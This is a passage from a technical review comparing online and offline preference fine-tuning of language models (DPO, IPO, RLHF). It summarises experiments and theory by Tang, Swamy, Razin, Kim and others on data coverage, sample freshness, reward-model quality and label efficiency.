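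### Over-optimisation curves

Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its reverse KL from the starting policy. Comparing the methods after equal numbers of updates would be misleading, because one may move away from the starting policy faster.

In both online and offline training, the win rate rises as the policy moves away from its starting point, then peaks and falls even though the policy is still getting better at its training objective, a pattern known as over-optimisation. In online training, one likely cause is that the proxy became less accurate as the policy's responses grew less like the stored ones.

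Online training performed better than offline training at equal KL, and its peak performance was also higher on all four datasets. The gap between the peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness. The plots do not account for compute, and online training uses more because it has to train a proxy and generate responses.

### The same pairs in a different order

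Online training may win because its data is better. As the policy improves, it writes responses that the stored dataset lacks. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run (4,000 batches of 32 pairs, with the proxy's labels) and training a new policy on them offline.

This reproduces the online run when the batches stay in their original order, because the starting model, data and updates are the same. The training losses of the two runs agreed to within about 0.1% for much of training. Tang and colleagues then shuffled the pairs at random, so the new policy received all the same responses and labels as the online policy, but in a different order. Overall, the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training and remained significantly worse than the online run.

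Chat Arena was probably the exception, since the shuffled pairs brought offline training much closer to the online result there. On that dataset, having the right responses may have been enough, regardless of their order. Tang and colleagues do not establish why Chat Arena differs.

They also varied the amount of shuffling, and performance dropped noticeably only when they shuffled heavily. The pairs apparently have to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily from the current one itself.

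### Stronger data and better classifiers

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the stored responses were too poor to learn from. They had the final online policies generate both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. These responses were much better than the stored ones, and the labels were more accurate than the proxy's. Yet an offline policy trained on them improved only slightly on its starting point.

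In the theory of IPO, the best policy improves on whichever policy generated the data, but here the trained policy ended far below that policy. Tang and colleagues suspect the mismatch arises because the theory assumes that the data source can produce every response. In practice, a strong policy covers only a small part of the possible responses, and the starting policy mostly generates responses outside that part.

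Two more datasets support this reading. The first paired responses from the starting policy with responses from the online policy after 800 updates. The second paired responses from the online policy after 800 updates with responses from the same policy after 4,000. Both datasets contrast better and worse responses, but offline training did clearly better on the first, about as well as on the original dataset, whose responses also resemble the starting policy's. Closeness to the starting policy mattered more than the quality of the responses or the contrast between them.

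Another possible explanation is that the proxy classifies preferences more accurately than a policy trained on the same pairs. The proxy's training accuracy was 70–90%, depending on the task, whereas an offline policy used as a classifier peaked at about 70%. The comparison is not entirely even, since the proxy processes both responses together and the policy scores each separately.

However, a policy's accuracy at ranking the stored pairs did not predict how well it wrote. The online policies wrote better but ranked less than half of the pairs correctly. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relationship to win rate. Offline training also lowered the probability of the preferred responses, as in the Olmo run described earlier. Online training lowered it too, but by less.

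None of the policies ranked pairs of their own responses significantly better than chance. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy would rank every such pair correctly, so even the online policies were probably far from optimal.

### A simpler loss and larger policies

The IPO loss compares a winner with a loser, and this contrast might itself cause the problem. Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with one that trains the policy to imitate each pair's winner and ignore the loser. Online training still did better, except on Chat Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. But training on the shuffled pairs now matched the online curve. Data order mattered for IPO but made little difference for imitation, where having the right responses was enough.

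With larger policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy, the gap between training on the shuffled pairs and online training shrank on two of the three tasks tested. The gap between ordinary offline training and online training shrank much more slowly. Larger policies therefore seem to depend less on the order of the data, but still benefit from responses that the stored dataset lacks. The trend comes from only three sizes, too few to show whether the remaining gap would close.

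### What the shuffling test means for coverage

The shuffled dataset has good coverage by one standard. Write $\mu$ for the average of the 4,000 policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{4000}$ that wrote the batches. This average gives every response at least 1/4,000 of the probability that any one of those policies gives it, so

$$\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le 4000 \quad \text{for every } t$$

The real ratios are probably much smaller, because neighbouring policies are similar. If the last 400 policies all generate a given response about equally often, the ratio for the final policy is at most about 10. The data source therefore has single-policy coverage of the final online policy. χPO's guarantee is based on this kind of coverage, but it was not enough for IPO.

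This result fits poorly with the explanation that online training wins only because its data contain the right responses. It is consistent with the theorem of Song and colleagues, which requires global coverage. The shuffled data cover only the policies that the online run passed through, so an offline run can still drift towards policies outside that set.

Coverage can also matter at each moment of training rather than over the whole dataset. In an online run, all 32 pairs in a batch come from the current policy. After a full shuffle, only about three come from any given tenth of the run, so most of the batch consists of responses that the current policy no longer writes or does not yet write. This would explain why shuffling only a little does no harm.

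A third way to reconcile the results concerns the KL penalty. Write $h$ for the winner's log ratio minus the loser's, with each ratio taken against the reference policy. The IPO loss is then

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = h^2 - \frac{h}{\beta} + \frac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

The middle term pushes the winner up relative to the loser, and $h^2$ holds the policy back. When both responses are fresh samples from the current policy, the average gradient of $h^2$ is exactly four times the gradient of the reverse KL:

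$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi}\big[\nabla h^2\big] = 4\, \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Each online update therefore includes a step against drift. On older pairs the equality fails, because $h^2$ then restrains the policy only at responses that other policies generated. Nguyen and colleagues propose that this faulty regularisation causes the gap between online and offline training. The imitation result is consistent with their view, since the imitation loss has no KL penalty for older pairs to weaken. But that loss also has no term that lowers a response's probability, so the result does not establish that regularisation is the cause.

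### Two other studies from 2024

Sampling new responses during training may help more when the reference policy rarely writes the best ones. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, used artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length. A reward model trained on stored comparisons scored the new samples. Fresher samples led to better results when the true reward favoured the shortest responses, which the reference policy rarely wrote, but made little difference when it favoured responses of average length.

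Losses that lower the probability of the losing response, such as DPO, also had their largest advantage over plain imitation of winners when good responses were rare under the reference policy. Online DPO, which combines such a loss with fresh samples, did best on the tasks where the optimal policy was far from the reference policy. This might explain why the gap varied so much between the datasets of Tang and colleagues, although their experiment does not show how likely the best responses were under the reference policy.

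In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared complete methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a 7-billion-parameter model. A reward model that was not used in training gave offline DPO an average score of 0.611. Iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own responses with labels from a learned reward model, scored 0.678, and PPO scored 0.718. When GPT-4 compared PPO's answers with offline DPO's, it preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and offline DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

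Xu and colleagues found that offline DPO worked better on a safety dataset when the starting model matched the data. When DPO started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, it produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. When that model was first fine-tuned on the dataset's own safe responses, the rate rose to 71.8%.

Their best-known result, from competitive programming, is weaker evidence about online sampling because the two methods did not share the same labels. PPO received test results for the programs it wrote itself. It raised the share of CodeContests problems solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while offline DPO solved none. PPO also needed careful engineering. On the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, a basic version cut a 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%.

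### How fresh do the samples have to be?

The tolerance for slight shuffling suggests that developers could sample less often. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this in semi-online experiments, refreshing the copy of the policy that generates responses only every *s* updates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics and on instruction following, using 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations for the latter.

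The table shows accuracy on NuminaMath test problems and results on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. The mathematics prompts also came from NuminaMath. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-controlled win rates. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

| Method | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
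|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Online training beat offline DPO by about three points in mathematics and 23 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the semi-online runs achieved most of that gain. Their only noticeable shortfall against fully online DPO, at *s* = 10 on Arena-Hard, almost disappeared with an older version of GPT-4 as the judge (59.4 against 60.1). Instruction training became unstable at *s* = 100, by which point the model had been through all the prompts about three times. How stale the samples can be without hurting training therefore depends on the task and the settings.

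The large gap in this experiment doesn't show how much sampling alone contributes, because the two sides shared a labeller but not a fixed set of labels. Tang and colleagues' design isolates that contribution.

In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO updated the reference policy along with the generator, while offline DPO kept it fixed, so some of the three-point gap may come from updating the reference. GRPO did nearly as well with a fixed reference, but its KL coefficient was a hundredth of DPO's. In the instruction-following runs, every method kept the reference fixed, so the larger gap there must have another cause.

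The gains did not carry over between tasks. Online DPO on conversations alone lowered accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on conversation and mathematics prompts together raised it to 57.3%, with an AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 65.6%. Lanchantin and colleagues did not run offline versions of these tests, so it is unclear whether online training causes more forgetting than offline training.

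Later work has put stale samples to practical use. *CoRe* (2026) describes a system that rewrites video search queries and is retrained every week. It builds a set of preference pairs once per phase, and the paper reports that this experience agrees with the finding that semi-online training closes most of the gap. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) goes further with a version of GRPO that samples only four times in 4,096 updates. Sampling this rarely saves memory and requires copying weights to the generator less often. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters.

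### When the labels are noisy

Online training depends on a reward model, so it can do worse than offline training when the labels are too poor to train a good one. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using a design close to that of Tang and colleagues. They relabelled Anthropic's dialogue data with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. Offline DPO trained directly on these labels. Iterative DPO first used them to train a second reward model, which started from the same checkpoint as the policy. In each of three rounds, the policy then generated several responses per prompt, and the second reward model picked the best and worst as a preference pair.

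The researchers also flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows results for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Each number is the average of the policy's two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | DP3O (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
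| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% | 39.9% |

With clean labels, iterative DPO finished nine points ahead of offline DPO, but took 2.67 hours of training instead of 0.92. With 45% of the labels flipped, each round of iterative DPO made the policy worse, because the reward model had learned little about true quality and its choices were treated as certain. The noise also hurt offline DPO, but offline DPO did not add new pairs labeled by the faulty reward model.

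The last column shows that some of the benefit of online training is available without sampling new responses. DP3O, Zhang and colleagues' method, trains a reward model on the stored comparisons and uses its estimated win probabilities as softer labels for the same pairs. If the reward model gives a recorded winner only a 60% chance of winning, the policy learns a smaller preference for it. Zhang and colleagues call the results comparable to those of iterative DPO, but with clean labels DP3O closed only about half of the gap. The other half may come from the new responses. With noisy labels, DP3O beat both alternatives.

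This does not contradict the finding that a policy's accuracy as a judge does not predict how well it writes. Tang and colleagues measured how well trained policies classify stored pairs, while Zhang and colleagues changed the labels the policy learns from.

A reward model can also mislead online training when no noise has been deliberately added. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 and kept the gain, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the reward model's biases, which an online policy can keep exploiting as its responses change.

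### Changing the offline algorithm instead

The gap may also come from how offline methods use their data. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) began by reproducing the gap with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With DPO, GRPO and a third method, versions trained online beat a frontier model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as versions trained offline.

They then trained on the same offline data with two changes. Every few updates, they replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained. They also limited the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each token, so that tokens with extreme ratios stopped influencing the update. With these changes, offline training matched online training.

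Liu and colleagues found that the changes work only when the stored responses are already fairly likely under the reference policy at the start of training. Tang and colleagues had found this to be the most useful property of an offline dataset. Liu and colleagues derive their method from a theory of how people misjudge probabilities, but their experimental result does not depend on it. The result is evidence that fresh samples are one way to keep updates close to what the policy currently writes, and that an offline method can sometimes get the same benefit by moving the reference and ignoring tokens that have drifted too far.

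## Why would sampling help if it adds no information?

When a reward model trained only on the stored comparisons labels the new responses, online training has no more evidence about people's preferences than offline training does. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the two should produce equally good policies. Yet online training did better by about six points in their experiments. They argue that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one, so a limited set of comparisons produces a better policy when used to train a reward model first. Later work confirms that separate reward models usually judge new responses better than DPO policies do, but disputes the reason.

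### The information argument

The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If one computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers, then $Z$ cannot carry more information about $X$ than $Y$ does:

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y)$$

Here $X$ is what people prefer, $Y$ is the stored comparisons, and $Z$ is every label that the reward model gives to a new response. The reward model also contains information from the starting model, but offline training begins from the same model. The reward model already determines the best policy, so a developer with unlimited computation could calculate that policy without sampling any responses.

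The inequality doesn't account for how hard it is to use the information in a dataset, which matters because every developer has limited computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measures of information for learners with limited computation, and computation can increase these measures. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which learned sophisticated strategies by playing games against itself, with no outside data. The order of the data can also matter under these measures, as it did when Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from an online run. Sampling could therefore make the existing evidence about preferences easier to use, even though the inequality means it can't add new evidence.

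### Two routes to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues describe training as projection, which means choosing the member of a class that lies closest to a target. Offline DPO projects the data straight onto the class of policies. Standard RLHF first projects the data onto a class of reward models, by choosing the one that makes the recorded preferences most likely. It then projects the reward onto the class of policies. Write $\pi_r$ for the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is the best possible policy for reward $r$. For any policy $\pi$,

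$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, maximising the RLHF objective means finding the policy with the smallest reverse KL from $\pi_r$.

A DPO policy also defines a reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so it is an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model outputs a score through an added layer. If the two kinds of model can express exactly the same reward functions, both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions and have the same best-fitting rewards. The best policy for such a reward is the DPO policy itself, so the second projection changes nothing.

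Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons, the reference policy generates both equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher by $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, because $\sigma(1.10) = 0.75$. The best policy for that reward generates A three times as often as B. DPO reaches the same ratio directly from the comparisons.

The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. It applies to the whole set of optimal solutions, so when the data don't determine a response's reward, both methods have the same solutions, good and bad. Swamy and colleagues also prove an equivalence between supervised fine-tuning and a variant of SPIN, a self-play method.

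### Which assumptions fail in practice?

The theorem assumes exact optimisation, which never happens with a neural network. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because optimisation is equally imperfect in both methods. But Tang and colleagues got different policies when they trained on the same pairs in different orders, so the course of training can affect the result.

The theorem also requires the policy class to contain the policies that minimise the loss, and the reward models to match the policies in what they can express. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, cite an early RLHF system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They worked out which method does better, given unlimited data and exact optimisation, when one class or both are too limited:

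| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win; they are equal if the classes match |

When both classes are too limited but match each other, online DPO can beat RLHF and offline DPO. However, online DPO in this analysis receives people's true preferences on its new samples, so its advantage may come from that new information.

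Shi and colleagues also found a difference caused purely by limited data. In their example, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features has an error of about $k \log d / n$. If $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, these are 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constants. A more practical fitting method guarantees only an error of about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, or 0.083, so much of the advantage depends on how well training exploits the fact that few features matter.

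### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested the theorem on TL;DR summaries with open Pythia models. They used the DPO loss and the same settings in every run, so only the training pairs and the reference policy differed. The explicit reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, was trained on the same 92,900 comparisons, and had one extra layer.

Each online run began by sampling 25 responses to each prompt from the starting policy, which also served as the reference policy. The reward model picked the best and worst responses as a pair. Sampling happened only once per run, so "online" here means a single fresh batch rather than continuous sampling. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones on 600 test prompts. The table shows win rates averaged over three training runs.

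| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of gradient steps, online DPO from the fine-tuned model had a win rate about six points higher than one epoch of offline DPO at both model sizes. On the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO gave a win rate seven points higher than a second offline epoch did. With 600 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about two points, so these gaps are unlikely to be chance.

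An extra round of online DPO also improved the policy's score on the training objective, which combines the likelihood of the recorded preferences with a reverse KL penalty, so the advantage did not come from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. Swamy and colleagues reported a larger gap of 10–12 points in an earlier version of the paper, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. That larger gap stayed roughly constant when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

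Redundant samples might help by making the optimisation easier, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when they follow from the others. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts used for sampling. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This is evidence that adding more samples doesn't help by itself, although the original batch may already have been large enough to provide the benefit.

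### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that there is a generation-verification gap, meaning that it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. In their maze example, a few successful routes, each preferred to failed ones, are enough to teach a judge that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point.

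A language model faces a similar problem at each token. With $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy, the best policy chooses the next token according to

$$Q(\text{text so far}, \text{token}) = \log \sum_{y} e^{r(x,y)}$$

where the sum covers every complete response that begins with the text so far and that token. An explicit reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy trained directly on comparisons has to learn $Q$, which depends on everything that could follow.

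Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose that the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward model, and the second searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies. They prove that offline training would find the same policy as RLHF if it were restricted to this smaller set, but they know of no practical way to restrict it without first training a reward model.

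Evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write comes from an experiment in which reward models of different sizes chose the best of up to 25 responses. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose nearly as well as one of the same size, and a larger one brought no clear improvement. A larger policy did improve the results.

They then designed two tasks on which the online advantage should disappear. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO won 23.2%. The other task replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference that isn't given to the model. A perfect reward model would have to contain the reference for each prompt, which is all a model needs to generate the best summary. Offline DPO scored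 0.354, online DPO 0.352 and two epochs of offline DPO 0.358.

Both results match the prediction, but they also have other explanations. Short responses are easier to cover. If a policy gives each token 1.5 times the probability the reference policy gives it, the ratio for the whole response is 7.6 after five tokens but about two billion after 53, the limit in the main experiment. On the ROUGE-L task, the reward model may have been poor, because the information it needed was missing. Online training also fails when noisy labels produce a poor reward model, as Zhang and colleagues found, however hard it is to write a good response.

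### Does a good judge have to be a good writer?

Swamy and colleagues found that explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies did. At 1.4 billion parameters, validation likelihood was 0.593 for the explicit model and 0.526 for DPO. They attribute the difference to DPO's implicit reward model having to learn something as complex as a model that generates text.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones without being able to generate correct ones. It can score every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one while increasing the probability of writing a correct response by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ relative to the reference policy. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this factor is 7.4.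 If the reference policy wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, such a model would write one at most about seven times in a trillion.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. A one-billion-parameter implicit reward model distinguished correct from incorrect routes in unseen networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit one, but the implicit model wrote no correct routes itself.

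Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than those trained with RLHF, but they conclude that it does not explain why implicit reward models are worse judges. They argue instead that implicit models depend too heavily on exact wording. When training raises the score of a winning response, an explicit model also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which tend to reflect meaning. An implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens, which takes probability away from alternatives. If the winner contains "scatters", the score of a paraphrase with "spreads" in the same place may fall.

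In a controlled test, both kinds of model were trained to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both were 100% accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing. The table shows average accuracy for six models of one to eight billion parameters, trained on ordinary preference data.

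| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

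Explicit reward models had a large advantage when the wording changed, but not when the subject did. This suggests that sampling can help because the policy generates wordings missing from the stored data, an explicit reward model scores them reasonably well, and training on them teaches the policy a preference it did not generalise from the original pairs.

Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence that the reward model itself matters. Their explicit model matched the true preference probabilities more closely than an implicit one with the same starting model and data. When they flipped training labels at random, the implicit model could memorise the false labels, while the explicit one stayed at chance. Their offline method, DP3O, also did worse with soft labels from an implicit model.

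### How does this fit with coverage?

Song and colleagues proved that RLHF needs weaker coverage than DPO, which seems to contradict the equivalence between the two methods, which holds for any coverage. But their proof caps the reward model's scores and not DPO's implied rewards, so the two classes of reward functions no longer match, and DPO can express some that the reward model cannot.

In both accounts, therefore, RLHF does better because first training a reward model rules out some policies. The cap in the coverage account excludes policies that stray too far from the reference policy, while the preference for simple rewards in Swamy and colleagues' account excludes policies that would score best only under a complicated reward.

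The two explanations differ on what more data would do. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between online and offline training to vanish with unlimited data, because the comparisons would eventually be enough to identify the best choice at every point in a response. This assumes that the data source can produce all the relevant responses. If it can't, the coverage account implies that offline training can still fail, however many comparisons it has.

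Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but argue that it is not the only cause. They note that adding a reverse-KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap, that some successful offline methods have no explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy, and that their online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation. The last argument is weak because the DPO loss restrains a policy only through the responses in its training pairs. Many policies wrote the stored TL;DR responses, whereas the reference policy wrote the pairs in each online run.

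In another experiment, Swamy and colleagues tested whether explicit reward models do better only because they benefit more from diverse data. They built a new offline dataset from pairs of responses by the fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO now won 56.8% of comparisons, and online DPO from the fine-tuned model won 58.8%. The gap shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is within the noise. They consider this unsurprising, since both methods trained on samples from the same model. But summaries were still as hard to write and as easy to judge as before, so a generation-verification gap alone would not predict the change. The result fits better with Tang and colleagues' finding that stored responses are most useful when they resemble the starting policy's own. GPT-4o's labels may also have helped offline DPO, because GPT-4o was the final judge.

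Another round of sampling, this time from the offline DPO policy, raised the win rate to 65.2%. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, but a second offline epoch added only 2.5 points in the main experiment. Fresh responses from an improved policy therefore seem to help even when the original data came from the starting model.

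## How many comparisons does labelling the model's own responses save?

In theory, labelling the model's own responses can cut the number of comparisons by a factor of hundreds, but only if the starting policy writes good responses often enough for some to appear in the first batches. Otherwise, the learner may collect many labels that provide no information about the best response. In the main experiments, online labelling produced better models, but it also used more labels, so these experiments do not measure the saving.

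### An AI judge in the loop

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of labelling the model's own responses. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a separate language model judges which is better, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair. The judge scores each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the response shown first.

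The policy was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was the large version. Human raters compared the best online DPO model with the best offline one, which had trained on stored human comparisons.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

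Much of this gain came from the quality of the labelling model. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, online DPO won 82.1% of summary comparisons against offline DPO when the large model did the labelling, but only 46.7% when the small model did and 35.8% when the labelling model was the same size as the policy.

Another run comes closer to isolating the value of online labels. Guo and colleagues trained online DPO with a fixed reward model that had learned from AI feedback, instead of having the large judge label each new pair. This version won less than 30% of comparisons against the version trained on the judge's labels. Both policies trained on their own fresh responses, so sampling alone does not explain the difference.

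Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 updates of 128 pairs, or 256,000 comparisons, before the model's behaviour visibly changed. Online DPO overtook offline DPO on summaries only after about 4,000 updates, or 512,000 comparisons. An AI judge makes labelling on this scale practical, but a single user could not supply so many labels.

### How coverage improves from batch to batch

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain how fresh labels could reduce the total. They study policies of the form

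$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ numerical features of a response and $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. These are called linear softmax policies. The target is the best policy for people's true reward, with weights $\theta^*$, and the learner's error is the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

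Kim and colleagues define coverage through features rather than individual responses. If the target policy's responses vary in length but the sampling policy's are nearly all the same length, comparisons between sampled responses reveal little about how much length matters. The coverage constant $C$ is the smallest number for which the target's variance in every feature direction is at most $C$ times the sampling policy's. $C$ never exceeds the largest ratio of the target's probability for a response to the sampling policy's, and it can be much smaller.

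In each round, the current policy writes $n$ pairs, people label them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. If the current policy is within distance $r_k$ of the target, then with high probability the next one is within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{a\, C(r_k)}{n}$$

Here $a$ collects constants and logarithms, and $C(r)$ is the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. A batch with good coverage brings the policy closer to the target. The policy then generates responses more like the target's, so its coverage improves and the same number of labels gives a smaller error.

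The table shows an example with the general bound $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3 and a batch size that makes $a/n = 0.01$. The last column uses the same formula for an offline learner that gets as many comparisons, all between responses from the starting policy.

| Batches labelled | On-policy distance | On-policy coverage constant | Offline distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 | 3.00 |
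| 1 | 2.01 | 56 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.3 | 0.90 |

The offline learner would need about 315 batches to reach the distance that the on-policy learner reaches in five. But the on-policy learner barely improves after the fourth batch, because coverage is already nearly perfect and only larger batches can reduce the remaining noise.

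The batches also have to be large enough at the start. With a third as many comparisons per batch, the first bound would be 3.48, which is larger than the starting distance, so the theory would not guarantee any progress. Kim and colleagues suggest labelling more pairs early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

### The two rates

Let $C$ now be the coverage constant at the starting distance $R$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target, Kim and colleagues prove that any learner limited to comparisons between the starting policy's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ of them in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs on the order of

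$$\max\left(C \ln \frac{R}{\varepsilon},\; \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The paper's introduction gives only the first term, which makes the advantage look exponential. The second term is the usual number of comparisons needed to average out noisy labels, and it remains whichever responses are labelled. The table uses $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$ and ignores constants and further logarithmic factors.

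| Target error ε | Offline | On-policy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 | 26 times |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 | 400 times |

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the second term dominates, and the saving has reached its maximum of $C/R^2$. Labelling the model's own responses therefore saves few comparisons when the starting policy already covers the target well.

These figures show how the requirements scale, but the constants are too large for them to serve as a labelling budget. Even with ten features and $\beta R = 1$, the formula guarantees progress only when a batch contains more than $280{,}000 \times C$ comparisons.

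The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the target, and that the target's responses vary in every feature direction. Each label must be a draw from people's true preference probabilities. If an AI judge supplied the labels, the policy would approach the judge's preferences instead.

A finding from Tang and colleagues suggests that successful training depends on more than coverage of the target. They trained offline on responses from their final online policies, with accurate labels, but the result was only slightly better than the starting point. On this theory, comparisons between those responses should be more informative than comparisons between the starting policy's, because a policy near the target has better coverage. In a linear softmax class, DPO has a convex loss, so training can find the minimum from any starting point.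 This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, which may need data near its current policy as well as near the target.

### What the experiments measured

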